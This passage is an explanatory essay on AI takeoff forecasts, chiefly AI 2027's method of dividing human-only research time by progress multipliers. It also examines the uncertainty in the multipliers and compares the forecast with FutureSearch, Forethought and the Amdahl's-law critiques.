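# Uncertain research speedups in AI takeoff forecasts and the spread of superintelligence arrival dates

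## What a takeoff forecast estimates

"Takeoff" is the period from full coding automation to superintelligence (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Superintelligence means AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. A takeoff forecast estimates how long takeoff will last. The best-known example accompanied AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year.

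Takeoff might be short because AI can do AI research. Better AI supplies more research labour, which produces better AI. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) applies this loop only to software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable systems. A company can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity. The forecast therefore holds hardware fixed and estimates how far better software could improve a company's AI.

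### The four milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the period into three steps between four milestones. The first milestone is the **superhuman coder (SC)**, an AI that matches the best human programmer on the coding in AI research while working faster and in many copies. With 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's top coder. In AI 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. People still contribute "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and interpreting the results.

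A **superhuman AI researcher (SAR)** can do all of a human researcher's job, including the parts that require research taste. By September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of one, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human and so doing roughly a year of work every week. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that doesn't require counting copies. A company has an SAR if it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best researchers in the world without AI.

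Kokotajlo and Lifland placed the **superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR)** above a company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one, with the gap measured as a ratio. In their small survey of people from AI companies, the best researchers' taste was worth about 3.25 times the median's, so two more jumps of that size put the SIAR at 3.25 × 3.25, or about ten times the best human. They speculated that it might take a thousand Earths, or a million, to produce one person that good, who would need a tenth of the experimental resources to make the same progress as the best human.

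**Artificial superintelligence (ASI)** extends the doubled gap from AI research to every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) later defined ASI as a system that, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could do 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, each at that far-above-human level.

The same 2025 model changed the starting point to the Automated Coder (AC), its main coding milestone, which can replace a company's entire coding staff but need not meet the SC's efficiency standard. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the AC as the point where the leading company would rather give up its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The newer SAR is also easier to reach, since it has to match the best researchers but need not also be 30 times faster and 30 times more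 numerous. SAR forecasts made in April 2025 and in 2026 therefore refer to somewhat different systems.

### Human-only time and the progress multiplier

Estimating directly how long each step will take is hard, because AI will do much of the work and get better at it along the way. So Kokotajlo and Lifland split the estimate into two parts.

One half of the forecast is the **human-only time** for each step. For the step from a superhuman coder (SC) to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), this is the number of years a company that has just built an SC would need to build an SAR without using the SC. Its human researchers would do all the work, with no added staff or new hardware, and no training run could use more computation than the SC's did. Nobody will ever observe this quantity. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the method's biggest weakness is that it is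 hard to know how even to ask about human-only years.

The other half is the **progress multiplier**: how many times faster AI software research advances with AI help than it would with humans alone. If one week with AI yields as much progress as 1.5 weeks without it, the multiplier is 1.5. Since December 2025 the AI Futures Project has called the same quantity "AI software R&D uplift". Dividing one half by the other gives **calendar time**, the time the step really takes:

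calendar time = human-only time ÷ progress multiplier

On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of a step that would take humans three years. At five times the speed, it takes a fifth of that time, or a little over seven months. In the full forecast, the multiplier rises during a step as the AI improves, but the same calculation applies at every moment.

The progress multiplier covers the whole research process, including the hours a team spends waiting for experiments to finish. It is easy to confuse with other speedups, such as increases in code output. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, examined a report that contributors at the AI company Anthropic were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa points out that this does not amount to eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. He focuses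 on researcher uplift, the rise in one person's effective output, which also differs from the progress multiplier.

The multiplier also excludes growth in computing power, which AI researchers do not speed up in the short run. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to that growth, so when OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10, the company's overall progress is only about five times the normal pace.

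Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the multiplier against the human workforce OpenBrain would have had if earlier hiring trends had continued, regardless of how many staff it actually has. Otherwise a company could raise its multiplier by firing people, because having fewer humans would slow the no-AI case and make the AI's contribution look larger. They concede that the rule is inelegant and ask for suggestions.

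### Where diminishing returns go

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a study by the research group Forethought, describes software improvements as harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones, and keeps that effect separate from the initial speedup AI provides. The AI 2027 method needs the same separation, and its definition of the multiplier provides it. The multiplier compares research time with and without AI from the same stage of the research, with the same problems remaining, so the human-only time already reflects how hard those problems are.

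Suppose the first half of a step would take human researchers one year and the second half three, because the easy ideas are gone by then. With a constant multiplier of 5, the halves take 0.2 and 0.6 years, or 0.8 in total. Progress is three times slower in the second half even though the multiplier is the same, because unaided humans would have slowed down just as much. A forecaster who noticed the slowdown and divided the multiplier by three for the second half would count the same difficulty twice and get 0.2 plus 1.8, or 2.0 years.

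AI 2027 works through a more extreme case. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given quality has been halving every year, and AI suddenly raises the multiplier to 100. The cost then halves every 3.65 days. If human science would have reached its limits after five to ten years, the AIs go through the same five to ten halvings and reach those limits after 18 to 37 days.

The multiplier can't be used to compare the pace of progress at different dates. Lifland told AXRP that the AI 2027 team had made this mistake in its companion forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive, by assuming that a multiplier of 2 would make software progress run twice as fast as before, indefinitely. He gave the example of an AI with a multiplier of a million, which would transform today's research but make very little progress once algorithms were close to their limits. The takeoff forecast avoids this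 mistake because, in his words, "we're comparing like to like".

### Ranges, ratios and random draws

Neither half of the calculation is known precisely, so forecasters give a range, usually in percentiles. The outcome has a 10% chance of falling below a forecast's 10th percentile and a 50% chance of falling below its 50th, which is the median. An **80% interval** runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th. If a forecaster's 80% interval for some step is two to eight years, she thinks there is a 10% chance it will take less than two years and a 10% chance it will take more than eight.

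Forecasts of research time are usually lopsided. A step with a median of four years can easily take five years longer than that, but it cannot take five years less. The **lognormal distribution** suits quantities whose uncertainty is more naturally expressed as a factor ("half as long, or twice as long") than as a number of years. The logarithm of such a quantity follows the ordinary bell curve. A lognormal with a median of 4 years and a 10th percentile of 2 must have its 90th percentile at 8, because 2 is half the median and 8 is double it. The long upper tail raises the average to about 4.6 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland used a lognormal for the step from SC to SAR, with a median of 4 years and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10, alongside a 15% chance that the step takes no time.

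To compare the widths of such distributions, it helps to divide the 90th percentile by the 10th. Call the result the **spread ratio**. For the interval of two to eight years it is 4. In a lognormal it depends only on σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm:

spread ratio = e^(2.563 σ)

A ratio of 4 corresponds to a σ of about 0.54. The ratio is a better measure here than the difference in years. Dividing two and eight years by a multiplier of 5 gives 0.4 and 1.6 years, so the difference shrinks from 6 years to 1.2 while the ratio stays at 4. The forecaster is still just as unsure how many times longer the slow case is than the fast one. However, the ratio is undefined when the 10th percentile is zero, as it is for the SC-to-SAR step once the 15% chance of no delay is included.

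Some of the estimates in this field are 90% intervals, which run from the 5th percentile to the 95th. They look wider than 80% intervals only because they cover more of the probability. For example, a lognormal distribution with an 80% interval of two to eight years has a 90% interval of roughly 1.6 to 9.7 years.

A forecast can combine several uncertain quantities with a **Monte Carlo simulation**, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. For example, a forecast might have two steps, with multipliers of 5 and 25 that stay the same in every run. One run might draw human-only times of 3 and 10 years, which gives 0.6 plus 0.4, or 1.0 year of calendar time. Another might draw 6 and 50 years, for a total of 3.2, and a third 2 and 5 years, for 0.6. After 10,000 runs, the computer sorts the totals from shortest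 to longest. The 1,000th is the 10th percentile and the 9,000th is the 90th.

### Durations and dates

All of this yields a duration. To get an arrival date, the forecaster has to add it to a starting date, and the starting date may be uncertain too. Medians do not survive that addition intact. Here are three equally likely futures:

| | Coding automated | Length of takeoff | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
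| Future A | 2028 | 1 year | 2029 |
| Future B | 2030 | 10 years | 2040 |
| Future C | 2035 | 1 year | 2036 |

The median dates for automated coding (2030) and superintelligence (2036) are six years apart, but the median takeoff lasts one year. Lifland gave AXRP a real example, in which his median dates for the Automated Coder and for AI that matches top human experts at virtually everything were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years. Subtracting one published median date from another can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how long takeoff lasts.

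The AI 2027 takeoff forecast assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, so its arrival dates for superintelligence are **conditional dates** that depend on that assumption. If takeoff then lasts between six months and three years, superintelligence arrives between September 2027 and March 2030. An unconditional forecast also has to allow for every other month in which the coder might arrive, so its range of dates is usually much wider.

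A conditional forecast also cannot simply be shifted to a new start date, because the speed of takeoff may depend on when it starts. Lifland thinks an early superhuman coder would suggest that AI progress needs less computing power and fewer new ideas than people feared, and so that takeoff will be fast. Daniel Kokotajlo was less sure of the link. Writing alongside the 2025 model, he suggested that a late start might bring an extremely fast takeoff, because so much computing power would have accumulated by then. A forecast can also be conditional on what people decide to do. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that an SAR would probably arrive during 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much.

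With the start fixed, the range of arrival dates depends on uncertainty in both human-only time and the progress multiplier. If a simulation varies human-only time but holds the multiplier at a single number, its range reflects only the uncertainty in human-only time.

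## How the AI 2027 forecast turned human-only years into dates

The AI 2027 takeoff simulation draws the human-only times at random and uses one fixed progress multiplier for each milestone. The table gives Kokotajlo and Lifland's inputs and the resulting dates. The dates are conditional on a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, and the ranges in brackets are 80% intervals.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to next milestone | Forecast date | Date in the AI 2027 story |
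|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 15% chance of 0; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | Mar 2027 (assumed) | Mar 2027 |
| SAR | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | Jul 2027 (Mar 2027 to Mar 2028) | Aug 2027 |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | Nov 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | Nov 2027 |
| ASI | 2,000 | – | Apr 2028 (Jun 2027 to after 2100) | Dec 2027 |

The story's dates differ slightly from the forecast's medians because Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting the forecast after they had settled the plot.

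The median human-only times add up to well over a century, as the April 2025 essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out, and the forecast compresses them into about 13 months. The multipliers came from rough breakdowns of research work and small surveys of researchers, while the human-only times relied more on judgement. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo had ideas about some of these times, which Lifland then extrapolated to the later milestones. The two did not have time to estimate every number independently, and they describe the result as closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's.

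### Estimating the human-only times

For the step from SC to SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked what the first superhuman coder might still lack, and considered four cases:

- It lacks nothing, or almost nothing (15%). People are bad at guessing which skills machines will find hard, and skill at coding might carry over to the rest of research. The human-only time is zero.
- It lacks skills that new training exercises could teach without using more computing power than the SC's own training did (25%). The exercises might include replicating a paper or predicting the result of an experiment. Human engineers would need about 2 years (1 to 4).
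- It lacks skills that would take much more computing power to train (30%). With hardware fixed, researchers would first have to make the algorithms more efficient, which would take about 5 years (2 to 15).
- It lacks something that nobody yet knows how to build, such as the ability to learn from very little data (30%). This would also take about 5 years (2 to 15). Kokotajlo and Lifland expected such problems to take years but not decades, because game-playing AI had overcome several similar ones in about a decade.

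The AI 2027 forecast then replaced the last three cases with the single lognormal distribution in the table. The lognormal fits well in the middle but slightly understates the slow end. Its 90th percentile is 10 years, whereas combining the three cases directly gives about 12. Another part of the forecast lists this percentile as 20 years, but the published calendar times fit 10, so the simulation evidently used that value.

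The later steps use an explicit rule for diminishing returns. Each doubling of all the human labour ever spent on AI algorithms multiplies the AI's research ability by the same factor. If the first doubling takes ten years of work, the second takes twenty and the third takes forty.

The jump from SAR to SIAR is defined as twice the jump from an AI that matches the company's median researcher to an SAR, so it needs twice as many doublings. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that by the time AI matched the median researcher, the field would have built up about 10 years' worth of research at the 2025 pace. They gave *A*, the human-only time from that point to an SAR, a median of 5 years and an 80% interval of 1 to 25.

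If *A* is 5, the total grows from 10 to 15 research-years, or by a factor of 1.5. Getting from SAR to SIAR then requires growth by 1.5 twice over, from 15 to about 34, which takes 19 more years. If *A* is 10, the total doubles to 20 and must then double twice more, to 80, which takes another 60 years. In general:

SAR-to-SIAR time = (10 + A) × [((10 + A) / 10)² − 1]

Putting the ends of the range for *A* into this formula gives 2.3 and 394 years, close to the published 2.3 and 380. The 380-year figure follows from the judgement that an earlier, smaller step might take humans 25 years, not from a direct estimate of this step.

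The middle case uses an optimistic estimate of how much research speeds up progress: a 50% increase in total research raises the progress multiplier about fivefold, or roughly four doublings of the multiplier for each doubling of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland compared this with estimates by Tom Davidson, who had built an earlier economic model of takeoff. His best guess for a similar quantity was two doublings in 2022 and 1.2 by 2025. They replied that he mainly measured how much less compute newer algorithms need to match old performance, which misses the value of abilities that older algorithms could not reach with any amount of compute. The disagreement matters a good deal to the forecast because setting *A* to 10, which implies about 2.3 doublings and is close to Davidson's 2022 figure, raises the human-only time for this step from 19 years to 60.

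AI 2027 measures the distance from SIAR to ASI in SAR-to-SIAR jumps. Its guess is that an AI would need a little less than one more jump to far surpass the best researcher in the whole field, and about another half jump to extend that lead to every other kind of thinking. The median estimate is 1.5 jumps, with an 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5. In the middle case, one jump multiplies total research by 2.25, so 1.5 jumps multiply it by 2.25^1.5, or about 3.4. That takes roughly 80 more human-only years. The simulation, which draws both *A* and the number of jumps at random, gives a median of 95 years.

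The upper end reaches a million years because the number of jumps is an exponent in this calculation. With *A* still at 5, a draw of 7.5 jumps gives almost 15,000 years. A higher *A* also makes each jump larger, and the two effects multiply. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the resulting 90th percentile was "probably too high". *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* criticizes this part of the forecast more broadly, arguing that confidence in the final date should be lower than confidence in any single step because each guess builds on the one before.

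### From human-only years to calendar time

During the first step, the multiplier climbs from 5 to 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify in a footnote that it climbs exponentially, so each equal share of the work multiplies it by the same factor. Halfway through the work, it has reached about 11, rather than the 15 that linear growth would give.

They published the simulation's code and results but no equation for calendar time. The following formula is a reconstruction from that footnote. Let *H* be the human-only time for a step, and let the multiplier rise from *a* to *b* over the step. After *x* years' worth of human-only work, the multiplier is

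m(x) = a × (b/a)^(x/H)

The next small piece of work, dx, takes dx / m(x) of calendar time. Adding up all the pieces from 0 to *H* gives the calendar time *T*:

T = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

The average multiplier for the step is *H* divided by *T*. For the first step, this is ln(5) / (1/5 − 1/25), or about 10. The average is much closer to 5 than to 25 because the first half of the work, when the multiplier is lowest, takes 69% of the time.

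The next table compares the formula with the published results, in years. Including the 15% chance that the first step takes zero years lowers its median human-only time from 4 years to about 3.3.

| Step | Average multiplier | Median human-only time | Calendar time from the formula | Published calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 10 | 3.3 | 0.33 (0 to 0.93) | 0.3 (0 to 0.95) |
| SAR to SIAR | 64 | 19 | 0.30 (0.04 to 5.9) | 0.3 (0.04 to 56) |
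| SIAR to ASI | 594 | 95 | 0.16 (0.004 to 1,700) | 0.16 (0.01 to over 100) |

All three medians agree, which helps settle an ambiguity. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the multiplier as rising "over time", which could mean with the calendar instead of with the work completed. If it rose with the calendar, the last two steps would take 0.19 and 0.11 years, which do not match the medians. At the fast end of the last step, 0.004 and 0.01 years differ by two or three days.

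The upper bound of 56 years for SAR to SIAR is almost certainly an error. The formula gives about 6 years. A 10% chance of this step alone taking more than 56 years would also mean at least a 10% chance of the SIAR arriving after 2083, but the 90th percentile for its arrival in the forecast's own summary table is 2034. A missing decimal point would explain the discrepancy, because 5.6 years fits both the formula and the table.

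One example run has a fast first step, one a middling one and one a slow one, each with a matching value of *A*. All three use 1.5 jumps for the last step. The simulation links *A* to the first step in the same way, with a correlation of 0.8.

| | Fast run | Middle run | Slow run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* (human-only years) | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Human-only years for the three steps | 2, 5, 13 | 4, 19, 80 | 10, 131, 2,285 |
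| Calendar years for the three steps | 0.20, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.40, 0.29, 0.13 | 1.0, 2.1, 3.8 |
| Superintelligence arrives | Jul 2027 | Jan 2028 | early 2034 |

In the fast and middle runs, each step takes less time than the one before because the multiplier grows faster than the difficulty of the research. In the slow run, the difficulty grows faster, so each step takes longer. Small early differences therefore become very large. The AI Futures Project estimated that, at the old model's median settings, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. It also called the old model more "binary" than its successor, meaning that it gave more probability to very fast and very slow takeoffs, and attributed this mainly to the old model's lack of any growth in computing power.

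That omission also affects how to read the forecast's upper bound of "after 2100". At an average multiplier of 594, a million human-only years would take about 1,700 calendar years. Companies would presumably build more and better chips in even a tenth of that time, which the simulation leaves out. The bound therefore describes how long software research might take on fixed hardware, and is a poor guide to when superintelligence would arrive. Readers could also easily miss the slow tail. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* notes that the published chart appears to fall to zero around the start of 2032, even though its legend gives a 90th percentile after 2100.

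The long tails also push the median later. The three median calendar times add up to about 0.8 years, which would put superintelligence around the start of 2028. The simulation's median is a few months later, in April 2028.

### The uncertainty left out of the multipliers

The three runs above have identical multipliers but very different human-only times. The last step would take humans 2,285 years in the slow run and 13 years in the fast run, and in both runs AI speeds up the research 594 times on average.

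Kokotajlo and Lifland list among the forecast's limitations that they did not have time to model uncertainty in the progress multipliers or growth in computing power, and they suggest modeling both in future work. In *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, the notes that accompany the code, Jurkovic and Lifland also cite a lack of time and invite others to extend the simulation or run it with their own numbers.

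With the multipliers fixed, the 80% interval for SAR to SIAR has the same spread ratio, about 165, in human-only years and in calendar years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland did publish a second opinion. They asked four professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, to estimate the first two steps:

| | Kokotajlo and Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR, calendar years | 0.3 (0 to 0.95) | 0.55 (0 to 2.1) |
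| SAR to SIAR, human-only years | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 11.5 (1.75 to 27) |
| SAR to SIAR, calendar years | 0.3 (0.04 to about 6) | 1 (0.1 to 2.1) |

All four forecasters contributed to the first row, and three of them contributed to the other two rows, assuming that an SAR arrives in 2027. The forecasters' estimate for the first step puts the SAR in October 2027, three months later than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median. They gave no human-only time for that step, so it is unclear whether they expected more work or a smaller speedup.

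The FutureSearch forecasters thought humans alone would need 11.5 years to get from SAR to SIAR, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of 19. Yet they expected the step to take one calendar year, about three times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland expected. Fitting 11.5 human-only years into one calendar year implies an average multiplier of 11 or 12, whereas the simulation uses 64. At 64, the same research would take a little over nine weeks.

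Dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate of the multiplier, especially with three forecasters, but the ends of their ranges give similar values, about 18 at the fast end and 13 at the slow end. Some of the gap may come from factors other than research speed. *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (FutureSearch, 2025) also argues that governments might intervene and that AI companies might prioritize consumer products over automating their own research. If the forecasters included such delays in their calendar times, the multiplier they had in mind would be higher than 11 or 12.

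FutureSearch's main technical objection concerns research speed. It expects real-world experiments, which can take weeks or months, to slow automated research. It adds that programmers and researchers need to know a lot about their organisation and colleagues to make good decisions. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multipliers already allow for some waiting on experiments, so the two groups disagree about how much to allow.

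The FutureSearch forecasts are also much less spread out at the slow end than Kokotajlo and Lifland's. The FutureSearch 90th percentile is 27 years rather than 380 for the human-only time from SAR to SIAR, and 2.1 years rather than about 6 for the calendar time. FutureSearch's forecasters expected a slower typical takeoff than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, but thought it less likely that software research would stall for many years between these two milestones.

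## Where the speedup numbers come from and how uncertain they are

The AI 2027 simulation uses progress multipliers of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated a range for each of the two lower multipliers, but entered only a single number from near the middle of each range into the simulation. They gave no range for 250 or 2,000, which they got by scaling up the 25.

### The superhuman coder

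Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder (SC) would speed up the coding in AI research about 100 times. Research as a whole would speed up far less, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and work out what the results mean. So they asked how a company with almost free coding could get more research out of the computing power it already has. They listed five effects:

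| Effect | Change in research speed |
|---|---|
| Moving computing power to the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less computing power on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Running more elaborate experiments that test more at once | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Losing diversity, because every copy has the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 times |

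The first effect is the largest. If a company today gave its best team all its computing power instead of a fifth of it, the team might work only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would often sit idle while people wrote code. With a superhuman coder, the team could start each experiment soon after the last one finished, and might work about five times as fast.

Multiplying the five effects gives 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland warned that their real uncertainty was larger. One reason is that the interval is this narrow only if the five effects vary independently, so that a low value for one tends to offset a high value for another. Several of them, however, depend on how much researchers can learn from limited computing power. The product would be 1.9 if all five effects were at the bottom of their ranges and 18 if all were at the top.

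They then rounded the estimate down to 5. The list leaves out any help the SC might give in choosing experiments, and including it would raise the estimate. But a longer list of the same kind gave an implausibly high number for the superhuman AI researcher, which suggested that the method tends to overestimate.

### The superhuman AI researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in three ways. The table shows the results alongside the SC estimate. The last column shows the spread ratio calculated from each 90% interval, assuming the distributions are lognormal.

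| Estimate | Central value | 90% interval | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC, list of effects | 5.8 | 3.4 to 10 | 2.3 |
| SAR, list of effects | 417 | 130 to 1,900 | 8 |
| SAR, step-by-step scenario | 26 | 8 to 139 | 9 |
| SAR, direct survey | 24 | 5 to 112 | 11 |

The step-by-step scenario starts with an ordinary AI company and changes one thing at a time:

1. Every researcher works 30 times as fast, but the company gets no more computing power. Each researcher now has a thirtieth as much of it per hour of thinking, which cuts progress per hour of thinking to about 22% of normal. Thirty times 22% is roughly **7**.
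2. The company gets 30 times as many researchers. They all need the same computers, but they can design experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and do more work that needs little computing, such as theory. This multiplies progress by **3** (1.5 to 6).
3. Everyone becomes as good as the company's best researcher, for a further factor of **2.5** (1.25 to 5).
4. The researchers become copies of one another and lose the benefit of different perspectives. Kokotajlo and Lifland called their factor for this, **0.25 to 0.95**, a wild guess.

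Multiplying the steps together gives 26.

The 22% in the first step comes from an informal poll of six AI safety researchers. Their median answer was that with a tenth of their computing power, they would work at 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at the leading companies uses more computing power, and then extended the estimate from a tenth of the computing power to a thirtieth.

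The 2.5 in the third step comes from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company staffed entirely by people as good as its best researcher would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely by median researchers. Real companies already employ some of these top researchers, so Kokotajlo and Lifland counted only half of the gain on a multiplicative scale, taking the square root of 6.25 to get 2.5.

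They gave no interval for the first step, although the six answers it was based on ranged from 20% to 100% of current speed. Extending those answers to a thirtieth of the computing power gives a range of about 3 to 30, instead of 7. The poll's unadjusted median of 60% would give about 14, which would double the final estimate to around 50.

In the direct survey, conducted in March 2024, five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered a similar scenario. Their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, each working 30 times as fast, while computing power kept growing at its usual rate. Their estimates of how much faster AI would progress overall ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the mean to get a figure for software alone, since growth in computing power supplies about half of normal progress. They then multiplied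 by 2.5 to account for every copy being as good as the best researcher, which gave 24 after rounding.

They were surprised that the two estimates were so close, and settled on 25. But both estimates include the 2.5 from the same eight people, so an error in that number would move both in the same direction. Each estimate's interval also runs from below 10 to above 100.

Kokotajlo and Lifland discarded the 417 because it felt too high. The five employees' answers support that decision. When the employees estimated separate effects, such as catching bugs before an experiment runs, the estimates multiplied together came to 14, almost three times their direct answer of 5. The effects may overlap, so that multiplying them counts some gains twice. The SC estimate of 5.8 also comes from a list of effects, and shrinking it in the same proportion would give a multiplier of about 2.

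### Multipliers beyond human level

The step from SAR to the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) multiplies research speed by about 10, raising the multiplier from 25 to 250. The factor of 10 is roughly the square of 3.25, the estimate from the survey of eight for the gap in research taste between a company's best and median researchers.

Squaring the survey answer magnifies any error in it. If the best researchers' taste were only twice as valuable as the median researcher's, the SIAR would be 4 times as productive as the SAR instead of 10 times. If it were five times as valuable, the factor would be 25. In its 2026 forecast update, the AI Futures Project used median estimates of 4 to 4.35 for this ratio, which would make the factor 16 to 19.

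Kokotajlo and Lifland thought artificial superintelligence (ASI) was about 1.25 SAR-to-SIAR jumps beyond SIAR. At a factor of 10 per jump, that would multiply the research speedup by 18. They lowered this multiplier to 8 because they expected research to yield less as software approached its limits, which gave a speedup of 2,000 for ASI.

Any error in the SAR estimate changes the SIAR and ASI estimates by the same proportion. If the SAR multiplier were 8, the bottom of the scenario's 90% interval, the same factors would give 80 for the SIAR and 640 for ASI. If it were 139, they would give 1,390 and about 11,000. The factors are also uncertain, which widens the range further.

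In the AI 2027 story, the multiplier reaches a million by 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland said they were very uncertain where it would level off and had put little effort into the question, since the story would go much the same if the multiplier stopped at 1,000. They expected high values because, they argued, research taste varies enormously among people with no sign of a ceiling near the top, and it would be a coincidence if the best human researcher were close to the best possible one.

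They also pointed out that very large multipliers are hard to interpret as measurements of speed, because AI may eventually make discoveries that unaided humans never could, and for those discoveries the multiplier is infinite.

### Forethought's range for full automation

Forethought's August 2025 study, by Davidson and Houlden, starts with a range for how much faster software would improve if a company could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. The range is 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Every doubling within the range is equally likely, so a value between 2 and 4 has the same 25% probability as one between 16 and 32. The spread ratio is about 9, similar to those for the SAR.

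Davidson and Houlden considered several estimates:

- The March 2024 survey's direct answer of 5, doubled to convert it from overall progress to software progress, gives **10**.
- The same survey's separate effects, which multiply to 14, give **28** after the same conversion.
- AI 2027's poll about reduced computing power gives **21**, which is the product of the first two steps in the scenario above.
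- A simple economic model of research gives **15**.

Their median is lower than all four estimates. Other forecasters judged the range separately, but much of their evidence was the same. Three of the four estimates rest on the five-person survey or the six-person poll, so they provide little confirmation of AI 2027's numbers.

Forethought's system is also weaker than an SAR, because its AIs match a company's existing researchers instead of its best one. Davidson and Houlden thought it was probably closer to a superhuman coder, for which AI 2027 uses a speedup of 5. Adjusting Forethought's median of 8 to describe an SAR, using AI 2027's factors for better researchers (2.5) and lost diversity (about 0.5), gives about 10, less than half of AI 2027's 25. Davidson and Houlden might choose a larger adjustment, though, since they expected a large gain from raising the AIs to the best researcher's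 ability.

### The dispute over Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes how much a whole process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If 10% of the work stays at its old speed, the whole process can never go more than ten times as fast, however fast the other 90% becomes. Critics of large multipliers argue that some of the work in AI research, such as gathering data from people, will stay at its old speed.

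Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that better decisions can make the slow work more productive. Suppose setting up and running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not speed it up at all. Amdahl's law seems to limit the gain to a factor of two. But if AI chooses experiments that are each three times as informative, the company learns three times as much from the same amount of slow work.

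Steve Newman, who had made the Amdahl's-law case against AI 2027, thought this answer was too simple. AI research also involves cleaning data, designing tests and managing large training runs, among other things, and choosing better experiments cannot make up for slowness in all of them. In his example, a research process has 200 activities, and AI is no better than people at ten of them. If those ten make up 1% of the work, the multiplier cannot exceed 100, which is well below the SIAR and ASI multipliers.

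The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the milestone definitions rule this out. An SAR can do everything the best human researchers do, 30 times as fast. Even if it is no more skilled than they are at the last 1% of the work, it still does that work 30 times as fast, which raises Newman's limit from 100 to 3,000.

Newman accepted the point and withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would hold back progress after each milestone. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, whereas the forecast needs an AI that can do almost everything needed to build better models. He then doubted the human-only times instead, because an AI with no important weaknesses might take much longer to build than the forecast allows.

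The definitions do not keep human speed from limiting the SC's multiplier in the same way, because people still largely choose and interpret the experiments, and the whole process can go only as fast as that work allows.

Computing power still limits the speedup. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can think 30 times as fast as a human, but an experiment that needs 1,000 chips for a week still needs them for a week. Greenblatt considered this limit the central issue. Large multipliers require AI to learn far more from each experiment, and he thought that much better research taste and flawless execution might make a fixed amount of computing power over 100 times as useful. Even so, he thought AI 2027's multipliers were too high. He also thought its estimates of how long humans would take without AI help were somewhat too long. On balance, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff than AI 2027 did,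 with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

Forethought also describes a thought experiment by Greenblatt and Lifland that approaches the question from the other direction. In it, an AI company has the same computers but a thirtieth as many researchers, each thinking at a thirtieth of normal speed. Anyone who expects that company to make far slower progress has some reason to expect far faster progress from more numerous and faster researchers. But the two changes need not have equal effects, because the slow company would leave computers idle for lack of ideas, while the fast one would have more ideas than its computers could test at once.

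### Measuring the speedup from today's AI

Researchers have begun to measure how much current AI speeds up AI development, but they measure different things. **Coding uplift**, the speedup in programming alone, is usually higher than the progress multiplier. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times as fast, the researcher's work as a whole goes only 1.6 times as fast.

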